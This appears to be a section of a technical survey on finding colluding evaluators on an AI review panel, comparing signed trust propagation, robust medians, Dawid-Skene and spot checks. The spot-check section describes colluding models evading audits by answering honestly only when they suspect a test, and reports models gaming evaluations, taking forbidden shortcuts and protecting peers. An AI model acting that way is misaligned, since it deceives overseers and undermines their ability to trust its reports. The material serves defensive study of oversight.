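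In *Adversarial Robustness of Link Sign Prediction in Signed Graphs*, Zhou, Ai and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can make sign prediction less accurate without knowing the prediction method. Their attack repeatedly flips whichever sign most reduces the share of balanced triangles. Flipping 20% of the signs cut that share from 85–90% to about 10% on four networks, and all nine existing methods they tested became less accurate.

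Changing signs until the triangles are balanced again can make the graph less accurate. On Bitcoin-Alpha, this raised the share of balanced triangles from 11% to 96%, but lowered the share of signs that matched the original graph from 80% to 64% and the AUC of predictions from 0.65 to 0.62. A balanced graph can still have the wrong signs, because 100 evaluators who all rate one another can be divided into two camps in 2⁹⁹ ways, and each division gives a different perfectly balanced table.

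Zhou and colleagues therefore built a defence that doesn't try to recover the original signs. It trains a neural network to give members similar profiles in the attacked graph and in a more balanced version of it. They compared it with UGCL, an earlier neural network that was usually the strongest or second strongest of the nine:

| | Defence, no attack | Defence, 20% flipped | UGCL, no attack | UGCL, 20% flipped |
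|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Slashdot | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Epinions | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The defence clearly helps on Slashdot. On Bitcoin-Alpha, its AUC falls slightly more than UGCL's and remains higher only because it started higher.

In *Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations* (October 2026), Zhang and Zhang calculated which edge changes most harm methods that combine information from a member's neighbours. For a simple method that multiplies each neighbour's features by the sign of the edge and adds them up, flipping a sign contributes four times as much to the expected squared change in the results as adding or deleting the same edge. Changes to edges that share a member reinforce each other if they go in the same direction and involve similar neighbours,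 as when similar colluders all praise or all denounce the same evaluator.

An attack based on this analysis changed a number of edges equal to 5% of the total. It lowered AUC by only about 0.01 on a Bitcoin network and by 0.03 to 0.08 on two much smaller graphs, where results varied widely between runs. Zhu and colleagues' attacks probably did much more damage partly because they also corrupted the predictor's training data. Zhang and Zhang trained their predictor on clean edges and changed the graph afterwards.

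Zhang and Zhang's attack also tended to add positive edges inside communities and negative edges between them, which makes a graph look more balanced. A detector based on loss of balance could therefore miss the attack. They leave defences to future work.

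## What the signs cannot show without a majority or an outside check

The signs show only which evaluators side with each other. Even if an algorithm uses them to sort the panel perfectly into two camps, the developer needs either an assumption about how many evaluators are honest or a fact from outside the graph to decide which camp to believe.

### Two camps that mirror each other

Suppose a panel has as many colluders as honest evaluators. The honest ones endorse one another and denounce every colluder, without a single mistake, and the colluders do the reverse. With two evaluators in each camp, the table of signs is:

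| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | + | − | − |
| B | + | | − | − |
| C | − | − | | + |
| D | − | − | + | |

Either A and B or C and D could be the honest pair. The table is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the table gives the same scores. If those scores favor A and B, they are right in one case and wrong in the other. Several of the earlier rules favor neither pair. EigenTrust with an even restart gives each evaluator 25%. The leading eigenvector separates the pairs, but scores of +1, +1, −1, −1 fit the table as well as −1, −1, +1, +1. More ratings would not help, because the colluders can copy whatever the honest pair does.

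*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) gives a general version of this argument. If there are 40 honest evaluators, 40 colluders that mirror them and 20 more colluders that rate at random, the developer can't tell the two groups of 40 apart. The other 20 don't help, because they are dishonest whichever group of 40 is honest. No rule can identify even one honest evaluator with certainty unless honest evaluators are a majority.

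A bare majority of honest evaluators is enough if every evaluator rates every other and the honest ones make no mistakes. Alon and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about a factory whose 100 machines test one another, of which exactly 51 work. Each working machine is approved by the 50 other working machines, while a faulty one can be approved by at most the 48 other faulty ones, so counting approvals shows which machines work. With 50 working machines and 50 faulty ones, the tests may not show whether any particular machine works.

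In the example panel, each honest evaluator would get at least 79 endorsements and each colluder at most 19. But the graph would look the same if the 80 were colluding and the 20 were honest. The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the graph to justify assuming an honest majority, for example by asking how many separate suppliers would have had to conspire. A single supplier could break that assumption with 51 modified copies of a model.

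The assumption has to hold for the evaluators' ratings of one another as well as for their reports. All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested protected their peers in some way. A panel of such models might report accurately on the release decision and still lack a majority that rates its peers honestly.

An honest minority may be enough if the dishonest evaluators are divided. Forty honest evaluators would form the largest camp on a panel with three rival groups of 20. The developer would then rely on the rival groups not joining forces, since any two together would be as large as the honest camp.

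### Machines that test one another

The factory puzzle grew out of a theory that Preparata, Metze and Chien published in 1967. They wanted to find the faulty components of a digital system by having the components test one another. A sound component always reports correctly on the ones it tests, and a faulty one may report anything. If up to t components may be faulty, finding all of them requires that

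- there are at least 2t + 1 components, and
- at least t others test each component.

The mirrored camps explain the minimum of 2t + 1. With only 2t components, half could be faulty and imitate the rest.

To see why each component needs t testers, suppose only t − 1 others test component U, and all of them are faulty, so their reports about U can be anything. If U is sound, there are t − 1 faulty components. If U is also faulty but reports exactly as a sound component would, there are t, which is still within the limit. Every test result is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell whether U is sound.

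To be sure of finding 20 colluders in the example panel, the developer would need at least 20 ratings of each evaluator, or 2,000 in all. To find 49, the most it could be sure of finding among 100 evaluators, it would need at least 4,900 of the 9,900 possible ratings.

### Sparse graphs

These numbers become impractical for large panels. If 2,000 of 10,000 evaluators might be colluding, finding all of them would take at least 20 million ratings. Alon and colleagues show that classifying nearly all evaluators takes only a fixed number of ratings per evaluator, however large the panel is. The majority must be honest, and the graph must be a good expander, which means roughly that every small group has many connections to evaluators outside it.

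When the honest majority is comfortable, the method has four steps:

1. Link two evaluators if they endorse each other.
2. Group the evaluators into clusters, so that a chain of links joins all the members of a cluster. Each cluster is entirely honest or entirely colluding, because an honest evaluator never endorses a colluder.
3. Find the cluster that contains more than half the panel. The graph's connections ensure that nearly all honest evaluators end up in one cluster, and a cluster of that size must be honest.
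4. Use its members' ratings to classify the evaluators they have rated, which is nearly everyone.

This takes time proportional to the number of ratings. With a very thin majority, two clusters can remain, each with almost half the panel. The ratings still determine which one is honest, but Alon and colleagues' method for identifying it can take exponential time. They prove that a closely related problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for that problem is unlikely to exist.

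A similar method works when ratings go in only one direction. Alon and colleagues construct suitable graphs with no short loops. A developer could therefore assign ratings so that no two evaluators rate each other, which would stop pairs from trading endorsements.

In a badly connected graph, a small group of colluders can prevent the developer from identifying any honest evaluator with certainty. Suppose ten of the 100 evaluators are coordinators, who rate everyone and whom everyone rates. The other 90 work in ten teams of nine and rate only their teammates and the coordinators. Suppose also that the coordinators collude with one of the teams. The coordinators denounce everybody. The members of the colluding team endorse one another and denounce the coordinators, exactly as the honest teams do. All ten teams look alike, so the developer can't be certain that any particular evaluator is honest,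 although 81 of them are. If it picked a team at random, it would still have a nine in ten chance of picking an honest one.

The coordinators in this example denounce their own partners, so a search for groups whose members praise one another would miss ten of the 19 colluders. In *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*, Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2018) note that their near-optimal strategies for colluders depend on such denunciations within the group.

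Jin and colleagues measure a graph's resistance by the smallest number of colluders that can hide every honest member. This minimum is 50 if all 100 evaluators rate one another, but at most 19 with the ten teams. A fast algorithm always finds an honest evaluator if there are at most half that many colluders, even if the developer doesn't know the minimum. In the ten-team panel, the guarantee covers at most nine colluders. The honest evaluator's ratings can then identify others, and it can serve as a starting point for the clipped trust rule.

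Jin and colleagues prove, under an established conjecture, that no efficient method lets an attacker find even roughly the smallest hiding group in every graph. The proof concerns the hardest cases among large graphs, so it offers little protection to a panel of 100 with ten obvious coordinators. Jin and colleagues also warn that real auditing networks may have weak points that are easy to exploit.

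### When honest testers make mistakes

All these guarantees assume that honest evaluators never misjudge anyone they rate. A single mistake can defeat the clustering method in particular, because if an honest evaluator endorses one colluder and the colluder endorses it back, their clusters merge. The 80 honest evaluators in the example panel give 1,600 ratings to colluders if everyone rates everyone. Even if each of these ratings had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, there would be an 80% chance of at least one misplaced endorsement.

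Counting endorsements is more forgiving. If honest ratings are right 95% of the time, an honest evaluator gets about 75 endorsements and a colluder about 23, of which 19 come from its partners. But a bare honest majority is no longer enough. If colluders endorse only one another and honest ratings are right with probability p, k colluders on a panel of 100 get fewer endorsements each than honest evaluators only if

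k < (2p − 1)(100 − k)

The panel can therefore tolerate 47 colluders when honest ratings are right 95% of the time, 33 when they are right 75% of the time, and 16 when they are right 60% of the time. Groups of 33 and 16 were also the largest that failed to take over the leading eigenvector at those two accuracies when the signs between the camps averaged zero. Alon and colleagues leave open the general effect of honest mistakes.

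An honest majority can also disappear if evaluators adopt one another's opinions. Alon, Feldman and colleagues give an example in *How Robust is the Wisdom of the Crowds?* Applied to a network of 400 people, it has 40 experts, 30 of whom know the truth. An attacker places each of the ten mistaken experts in a separate group with four other people, who believe the expert. The 30 correct experts have no contacts. The remaining 320 people know no expert and guess, so about 160 end up on each side. The falsehood wins by about 210 to 190, even though three-quarters of the experts were right. This is another reason to collect ratings before evaluators see one another's, and to count only ratings that rest on first-hand evidence.

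### False identities

A supplier that can register evaluators freely can create its own mirror image of the panel. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule can resist false identities. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of edges, so that renaming the members changes nothing except whose name stands beside each score. An equal vote is symmetric, as are PageRank and fairness and goodness. (A rule that gives everyone the same score can't be tricked into raising anyone's, but it doesn't rank anyone either.)

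Suppose a supplier has one evaluator, X, on a panel of 100. It registers 99 doubles, one for each of the other evaluators. Each double rates X and the other doubles as its original rates X and the other originals, and X rates each double as it rates the original. Swapping every original with its double now leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give each double the same score as its original. If the scores are positive, the supplier holds more than half of all the trust without endorsement from anyone else.

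Denunciations don't prevent this. If every original denounces every double, the doubles can denounce the originals in return, and the graph is symmetric again.

Rules that start from a chosen node can resist the attack because the supplier can't copy the starting point. Maximum flow, for example, treats each endorsement as a pipe with limited capacity and scores an evaluator by how much can flow to it from the developer. Suppose the developer endorses A with a capacity of 3 and B with a capacity of 2, and A and B each endorse X with a capacity of 1. At most 2 units can reach X. If X registers 1,000 false evaluators and endorses each with a capacity of 100, none of them can score more than 2 either, because everything they receive must pass through the two pipes into X.

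This protects each score, but a developer that weights reports needs to protect the total. If it calculates a separate flow to each evaluator, each of the 1,000 false evaluators can score 2, for a combined weight of 2,000. It should instead send a single flow to all the reports, so that X and its false evaluators get at most 2 units between them. The clipped trust rule limits the total in a similar way when the developer counts the trust that reaches the reports. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* also proposes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's, for systems whose members do work for one another.

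Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, found that the harder a reputation system is to manipulate, the less information its scores tend to carry. This can happen with maximum flow. If A endorsed X with a capacity of 10 instead of 1, X's score would rise only from 2 to 4, because A receives only 3 units.

Maximum flow still can't keep out real colluders, since each misplaced endorsement is another pipe into the group.

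### Trusted seeds

Starting from a node that the developer has checked is honest also settles which of two mirrored camps to believe. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, tested this approach on about 31 million websites. TrustRank restarts only at trusted seeds, as EigenTrust does, and relies on good sites seldom linking to bad ones.

To find useful seeds, Gyöngyi and colleagues ran PageRank on the reversed links, which favours sites whose links lead to many others. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, because some spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its links. The researchers therefore kept only candidates that appeared in a major directory. One of them then examined the top 1,250 and accepted 178 as seeds. Colluders on a panel could use the same trick by endorsing many honest evaluators, which would make the colluders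 look like good seeds.

To measure the results, the researchers sampled 1,000 sites and could classify 748 as good or spam. They sorted all sites by score into 20 groups. Almost 20% of the usable sample in PageRank's second-highest group was spam, while TrustRank's five highest groups contained virtually none. That is a large improvement for 178 seeds, about one for every 174,000 sites.

TrustRank still scored some bad pages too high and some good pages too low. In a worked example with seven pages, one misplaced link gave a bad page a score of 0.13, above the 0.12 of a good page. Another good page scored zero because no page linked to it. On the real web, more than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank couldn't rank them against one another.

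A seed that passes one check may not stay honest. To reduce this risk, Gyöngyi and colleagues accepted only sites with an identifiable authority behind them, such as a university or a company. A developer could similarly prefer evaluators whose operators would suffer if a false report were discovered. But anyone who examines a site can see spam, whereas examining an evaluator beforehand may not reveal that it plans to lie about one release. The human restart in EigenBench avoids using any evaluator as a seed.

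### Spot checks

If the ratings have already separated the panel into two camps, the developer only has to find out which camp is honest, instead of testing all 100 evaluators. It can do this with a few items on which the camps disagree. If such an item has a yes-or-no answer, one camp must be right and the other wrong.

Suppose the honest camp is right on each disputed item with probability 0.8. The developer establishes the answers to five such items independently and trusts the camp that is right more often. The chance that this is the honest camp is

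10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 94%

The number of checks needed depends heavily on how accurate the honest camp is:

| Number of checks | Honest camp right on 80% of disputed items | Honest camp right on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 9 | 98% | 73% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 79% |

At 60%, it would take about 130 checks to be 99% sure. The calculation also assumes that the honest camp's errors are independent across items. If all five items involve the same blind spot, checking them gives little more evidence than checking one.

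The developer can do better by running checks until one camp leads by a set margin, instead of fixing the number in advance. If both camps are equally likely to be honest at the start, each check that a camp wins multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A score of five to nil gives odds of 1,024 to 1, but three to two gives only 4 to 1, the same as a single check. If the developer continues until one camp leads by three, it picks the honest camp 98.5% of the time and needs an average of 4.8 checks.

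### Colluders that recognise a check

Colluders can defeat this test by answering honestly whenever they suspect a check. The camps then agree on those items, and the developer learns nothing about which camp to trust.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) on how readily recent models think about being tested. The most striking case is Claude Mythos 5.2, which in 96% of runs of one pre-release test considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

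A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports some evidence of changed behaviour from a small experiment. In an environment designed to tempt it, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the model was told about the test rather than having to detect it.

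*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2's internal states linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that the published results don't show how the choices changed or by how much.

To see what such awareness could do to spot checks, suppose the colluders copy the honest camp's answer on every check they suspect and lie on the rest. If none of the five checks produces a disagreement, or the camps tie, the developer has to toss a coin. The chance of choosing the honest camp falls as follows:

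| Share of checks the colluders suspect | Developer picks the honest camp |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 96% | 56% |

If the colluders suspected 96% of checks, the developer would need about 125 to get five that they didn't suspect. This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or ignore the possibility.

Too much suspicion also hurts colluders. If they suspected 96% of real decisions as well, they would lie on only 4% of them. The AISI figure comes from a test, so it doesn't show how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. Colluders benefit from being able to tell a check from a real decision, so the developer needs to make the two look the same.

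This may be possible, at least for some models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated deployments that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real ones. But it was published in April, before the release of Mythos 5.2, and a developer would have to repeat the comparison for each new model. Asking the models whether they noticed the test is not enough. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

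Choosing the checks after the reports are in is more secure. The developer picks some real reports at random and pays for an independent investigation of those items. The evaluators can't recognise a check in advance because nothing marks an item as one. They may behave better if they know that such audits happen, which benefits the developer.

Random audits work well against evaluators that lie often. If the developer investigates one report in twenty, a group that lies on 50 separate items has a 92% chance of having at least one lie investigated. A group that lies only once, about the release decision, escapes investigation 95% of the time. The developer could investigate every release decision, but it would then have its own answer and would no longer need to weight the evaluators' reports.

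## How propagation compares with robust averaging

The evaluators' opinions of one another take a lot of work to collect, and colluders can falsify every opinion they give. The developer could ignore these opinions and combine the 100 reports in a way that a minority can't easily distort.

### Medians and trimmed means

The median is the middle report when the reports are sorted. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. For yes-or-no reports, the median is the majority verdict, so it differs from an equal vote only when evaluators report scores.

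Suppose each evaluator scores the model's danger from 0 to 10, and the developer will release the model if the combined score is below 4. The honest scores follow a bell curve around 5. The 20 colluders all report 0, which pulls the plain average down to 4.0. Their scores are also the 20 lowest, so the panel's median is roughly the 30th-lowest honest score instead of the 40th. The more the honest evaluators disagree, the further this lowers the median.

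The smallest group that can bring the combined score below 4 therefore depends on how much honest evaluators disagree:

| Standard deviation of honest scores | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean (20% off each end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 41 | 28 |
| 2 | 21 | 28 | 22 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 18 |

The median withstands the 20 colluders in all three cases, but at a standard deviation of 3 it is only 4.04 and no harder to move than the plain average. The trimmed mean fails against 20 colluders at that standard deviation because it discards the 20 highest honest scores along with the colluders' zeros.

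Colluders can move a median without reporting extreme scores. A report of 3.9 pulls it below 4 just as well as a report of 0, so a search for outliers might miss the colluders.

### A robust estimator for panels of language models

Judges often score several qualities at once, such as correctness and clarity. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) combines these scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. For a single quality, this is the ordinary median. To find the geometric median, the algorithm starts from the plain average. It then weights each judge by one divided by the distance between that judge's scores and the current estimate, averages again, and repeats until the estimate settles.

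The geometric median can detect an unusual combination of scores even when each score looks normal on its own. If the true scores for two qualities are both 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, a judge that reports 0 and 5 stays within the scale on both, but its report is 3.5 points from the truth.

Acharya and colleagues assume that each judge i has a probability α_i of failing on any given item. If it fails, its scores can come from any distribution. If it doesn't, its scores are correct on average, with some random error. For a plain average of N judges, the expected error is

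(1/N) Σ_i α_i (μ_i − y)

where y is the true score and μ_i is judge i's average score when it fails. If every judge fails 20% of the time and then scores 10 points too high, the average is 2 points too high, no matter how many judges there are.

A plain average has unlimited error in this model, but only because failed scores can lie outside the scale. If the developer rejects out-of-range scores, 20 colluders out of 100 evaluators can move the average by at most a fifth of the scale.

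The geometric median has a guarantee that also covers collusion. If a fraction a of the judges, less than half, may report anything and the rest are all within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is at most

r (1 − a) / √(1 − 2a)

from the truth. With 20 colluders and 80 honest evaluators within r, the limit is 1.03r. But honest evaluators outside r count towards a as well. If only 55 of the 100 reports are within r, the limit rises to 1.74r, and with 51 it is 3.6r.

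Acharya and colleagues also calculate the probability that enough judges will be close to the truth. For 100 judges with independent errors and an average failure rate of 20%, the 1.74r limit holds with a probability of at least 96%, where r depends on the size of the random errors. For three judges, the guaranteed probability can't exceed 31%. Correlated errors weaken the guarantee further, and at the correlations measured in the experiments there is no guarantee, even for 100 judges.

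Acharya and colleagues used 13 open-weight language models and three sets of responses with reference scores. They formed panels of three judges and replaced up to half of the individual scores with false ones. When they replaced 30% of the scores on one dataset with random extremes, the geometric median's typical error was 1.18 points, compared with about 1.45 for the plain average. With no false scores, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%.

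The geometric median improved most on the plain average when false scores could be enormous. On a scale from 0 to 4, the plain average had a typical error of about 4,951 points and the geometric median about 9.2. Neither result is usable, since even the worst possible scores within the scale would have had a smaller error.

None of these tests included a fixed group of colluders, because each score had the same chance of being replaced. But in two of them the false scores matched one another, as colluders' scores would. One test replaced scores with zeros, and the other replaced them with the mirror image of the correct score. In both, the geometric median's error was within 0.3 points of the plain average's on a panel of mid-sized models. With three judges, two matching false reports are a majority.

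### Reliability from patterns of agreement

Instead of limiting the influence of unusual reports, the developer could estimate how reliable each evaluator is from many past reports. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979. For yes-or-no questions, it gives each judge two accuracy rates, ψ for questions whose right answer is yes and η for those whose right answer is no. It then repeats three steps:

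1. Guess the right answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's ψ and η by treating the guesses as correct.
3. Make new guesses, weighting each judge by ln[ψη / ((1 − ψ)(1 − η))].

Parisi and colleagues point out that this procedure can settle on a poor solution if the first guesses are bad. A colluding group can cause this. Suppose the 80 honest evaluators in the example panel are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors, and the 20 colluders always give the same list of answers, which is unrelated to the truth. A simplified version that treats each round's guesses as certain gives these results:

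| | Guesses that are right | Estimated accuracy of an honest evaluator | Estimated accuracy of a colluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84% | 62% | 66% |
| After one reweighting | 69% | 58% | 81% |
| After two reweightings | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The colluders' 20 identical votes decide many of the close questions, so the first guesses match a colluder's answers more often than they match an honest evaluator's. The next round therefore gives colluders more weight, and after two rounds the guesses are identical to the colluders' answers, a worse result than the majority vote alone would have given.

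Among the agreement methods covered here, only Dawid and Skene's has a published test against coordinated judges. In simulations by Parisi and colleagues where 20 of 100 classifiers formed a cartel, the method was far from perfect when it started from a majority vote, but did much better when it started from the answers given by the leading eigenvector. With a cartel of 33, starting from the majority vote sometimes led to very inaccurate results.

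A newer method, described by Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, is designed for ratings on an ordered scale. If θ is the true quality of an item, the probability that judge i gives it a rating of k or higher is

1 / (1 + exp(−(α_i θ − β_ik)))

Here α_i is the judge's reliability. If it is near zero, the judge's ratings barely depend on quality. The thresholds β_ik show how lenient the judge is. On a five-point scale, AGORA estimates five numbers per judge, while Dawid and Skene's method estimates 20 because it ignores the order of the ratings.

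Ahn tested AGORA on 1,600 news summaries (SummEval), 360 chat responses (Topical-Chat) and 19,725 translated segments (WMT22), using 100 random panels of five language models. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Median | 0.548 | 0.669 | 0.427 |
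| Trimmed mean | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.438 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.561 | 0.717 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

AGORA's gains over the plain average are consistent but small, at 0.005 to 0.026. On samples of 50 items, AGORA still beat the plain average on all three datasets, while Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the plain average on all of them. These are ordinary judges with no reason to lie, so the results show only how much each method helps or hurts when there is no attack.

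AGORA assumes that judges' errors are independent given an item's quality, and Ahn didn't test coordinated judges. The closest test used panels with two models from the same family. AGORA beat the plain average in 96% of these panels, but models that share some errors are a much weaker test than a group that gives identical answers.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate reliability from comparisons between pairs of responses. They extend the Bradley-Terry model, which EigenBench also uses, so that judge k prefers response i to response j with probability

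1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

where s is the quality of a response and a large σ_k means that the judge is unreliable. Using eight small open-weight models as judges, they compared the resulting rankings with human ones:

| | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' preferences | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Bradley-Terry, all judges equal | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Bradley-Terry with judge reliability | 0.51 | 0.60 |

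Most of the improvement comes from fitting a single ranking to all the comparisons. Estimating each judge's reliability adds only 0.01 or so.

The reliability estimates also depend heavily on consistency. On SummEval, their correlation with a judge's consistency (how rarely it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A) was 0.90, but their correlation with how well the judge matched human rankings was only 0.72. Colluders who follow an agreed ranking never contradict themselves in this way. Qian and colleagues didn't test such a group, but they acknowledge that a very consistent minority can gain weight even when it disagrees with everyone else.

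In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) address errors that judges share, such as a preference for long answers. They look for several hidden factors behind the scores and treat the one that explains the most shared variation as quality. This reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 datasets. But a colluding group's agreed answers could be the strongest factor, and the method would then mistake them for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to guard against picking the wrong factor.

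### Weights learned from outside answers

Human ratings can also set the weights directly. *Who Judges the Judge?* trains its reliability predictors on items that experts have scored. In one task, ten language models judged whether answers were supported by the documents they drew on. Weighting the models' scores by predicted reliability gave a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with the experts, compared with 0.58 for a plain average. Fixed weights fitted to the same kind of expert scores reached 0.65, so most of the gain came from having those scores rather than from adjusting the weights for each item.

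This method was not tested with coordinated judges either. Colluders who answer the training items accurately would earn high weights, as would colluders who recognise spot checks and answer those accurately.

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) tested weights against attackers, including in teams where three of the five agents were adversarial. It reports better robustness, but it relies on a separate judge model to rate the team's performance. On coding tasks, the judge is given a reference solution, which the developer wouldn't have for the release decision.

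### When most raters are dishonest

A few ratings of the developer's own can be enough even if most evaluators collude. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied n workers who rate n pieces of work by other workers. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items. The method has four steps:

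1. Give each rater a random selection of items.
2. Estimate which items each rater would put in the best fraction β, including items it hasn't rated. The calculation favours solutions in which large groups of raters have the same list.
3. Rate some randomly chosen items oneself.
4. Average the lists of the αn raters that fit one's own ratings best, and use the result to select the items.

The reliable raters form one large group whose lists are nearly the same. Colluders can form other groups of that size, but there can be at most 1/α such groups in total, so the manager needs only a few ratings of their own to tell which group to believe. Without those ratings, the manager might be unable to tell the honest group from a dishonest one, as in the earlier example of two camps.

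Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the average quality of the selected items is within ε of the best possible selection, on a scale from 0 to 1. Up to constant factors, this requires

1 / (β α³ ε⁴) ratings from each rater, and

ln(1/(αβε)) / (β ε²) ratings from the manager.

Neither number depends on n. The proof assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and put items in roughly the same order as the manager would. The other raters may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The manager should rate items only after everyone else has finished, so the colluders can't adapt to the manager's ratings.

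Suppose the developer wants to find the better half of a large set of items, with ε at 0.2. If 80% of the raters are reliable, the formulas require about 2,400 ratings from each rater and 130 from the developer. If only 40% are reliable, those numbers rise to about 19,500 and 160. Halving the share of reliable raters therefore makes each rater's work about eight times as large but adds little to the developer's.

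The true constants could raise or lower these figures, but the method clearly suits large rating systems better than a panel of 100. It also finds items that are good on average, so it can't guarantee the right answer on a single release decision. But the developer could treat each evaluator's past work as an item for the others to rate. The method would then use the same mutual opinions as trust propagation, without passing trust from one evaluator to the next.

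### What each method needs

| Method | Honest majority | Outside evidence | Shared items | Mutual ratings | What colluders can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median or geometric median | Yes, and a larger one if honest reports vary | None | The current one | No | Disagreement among honest evaluators |
| Dawid and Skene, AGORA, pairwise model | Not enough if colluders agree more closely | None | Many | No | Consistent agreement with one another |
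| Learned jury weights | Not if the weights are accurate | Many expert ratings | Items with expert ratings | No | Good behaviour on the rated items |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | No | Some ratings of one's own | Random, overlapping selections | Optional | Items where a small loss of quality goes unnoticed |
| EigenTrust with seeds | No, if few endorsements are misplaced | Trusted seeds | None | Yes | Misplaced endorsements |
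| Clipped trust rule | No, if denunciations offset misplaced endorsements | Trusted seeds | None | Yes | A member with a good record |

A median needs only the reports, but propagation also needs mutual ratings, which can take much longer to produce than the work they assess. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models answer 420 questions and score one another's answers. Answering took about 35 minutes, while scoring took 9.4 hours across three sets of conditions. Excluding self-ratings, each question needed 132 scores per round, and a panel of 100 models would need 9,900.

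Margalit and colleagues averaged the scores each model received from the others, without propagating trust. On two datasets with known answers, these averages correlated with accuracy at 0.90 and 0.87. Models' opinions of each other can therefore be useful without propagation, at least among honest judges. They didn't study models that misreport strategically.

### Where mutual opinions add information

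If all the evaluators report on the same items, agreement edges add no information, because the developer calculates them from those reports. Edges are informative when they are based on evidence that isn't in the reports, such as an evaluator's failed attempt to reproduce a colleague's tests.

Edges are most useful when evaluators examine different things. Suppose each of the 100 evaluators tests the model for a different dangerous ability. One reports that the model can help design a pathogen, and the other 99 find no danger in their own areas. The median report is "safe", but only one evaluator tested for pathogen design, and the developer needs to know whether to believe that evaluator. The opinions of colleagues who have checked its earlier work could help.

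When evaluators do examine the same item, the better method depends on whether honest evaluators have already recognised the colluders. In the earlier example of the clipped trust rule, they had recognised them in part, and the colluders got 9% of the vote. A group of 40 colluders would also get 9% if honest evaluators' total endorsement and denunciation of the group stayed the same. Under an equal vote, 40 colluders would win if more than a sixth of the honest reports were wrong.

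The equal vote is safer if the colluders behave well until the release decision, because a much smaller group can then flip the verdict under the clipped trust rule or EigenTrust.

These comparisons are calculations with assumed rates of endorsement and error. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares signed trust propagation with a median or another robust average of reports, using the same evaluators and colluding group. The simulations of personalised hitting time included a plain average, but of members' ratings of one another, not of reports. The tests of MiniRep included EigenTrust, which ignores denunciations.
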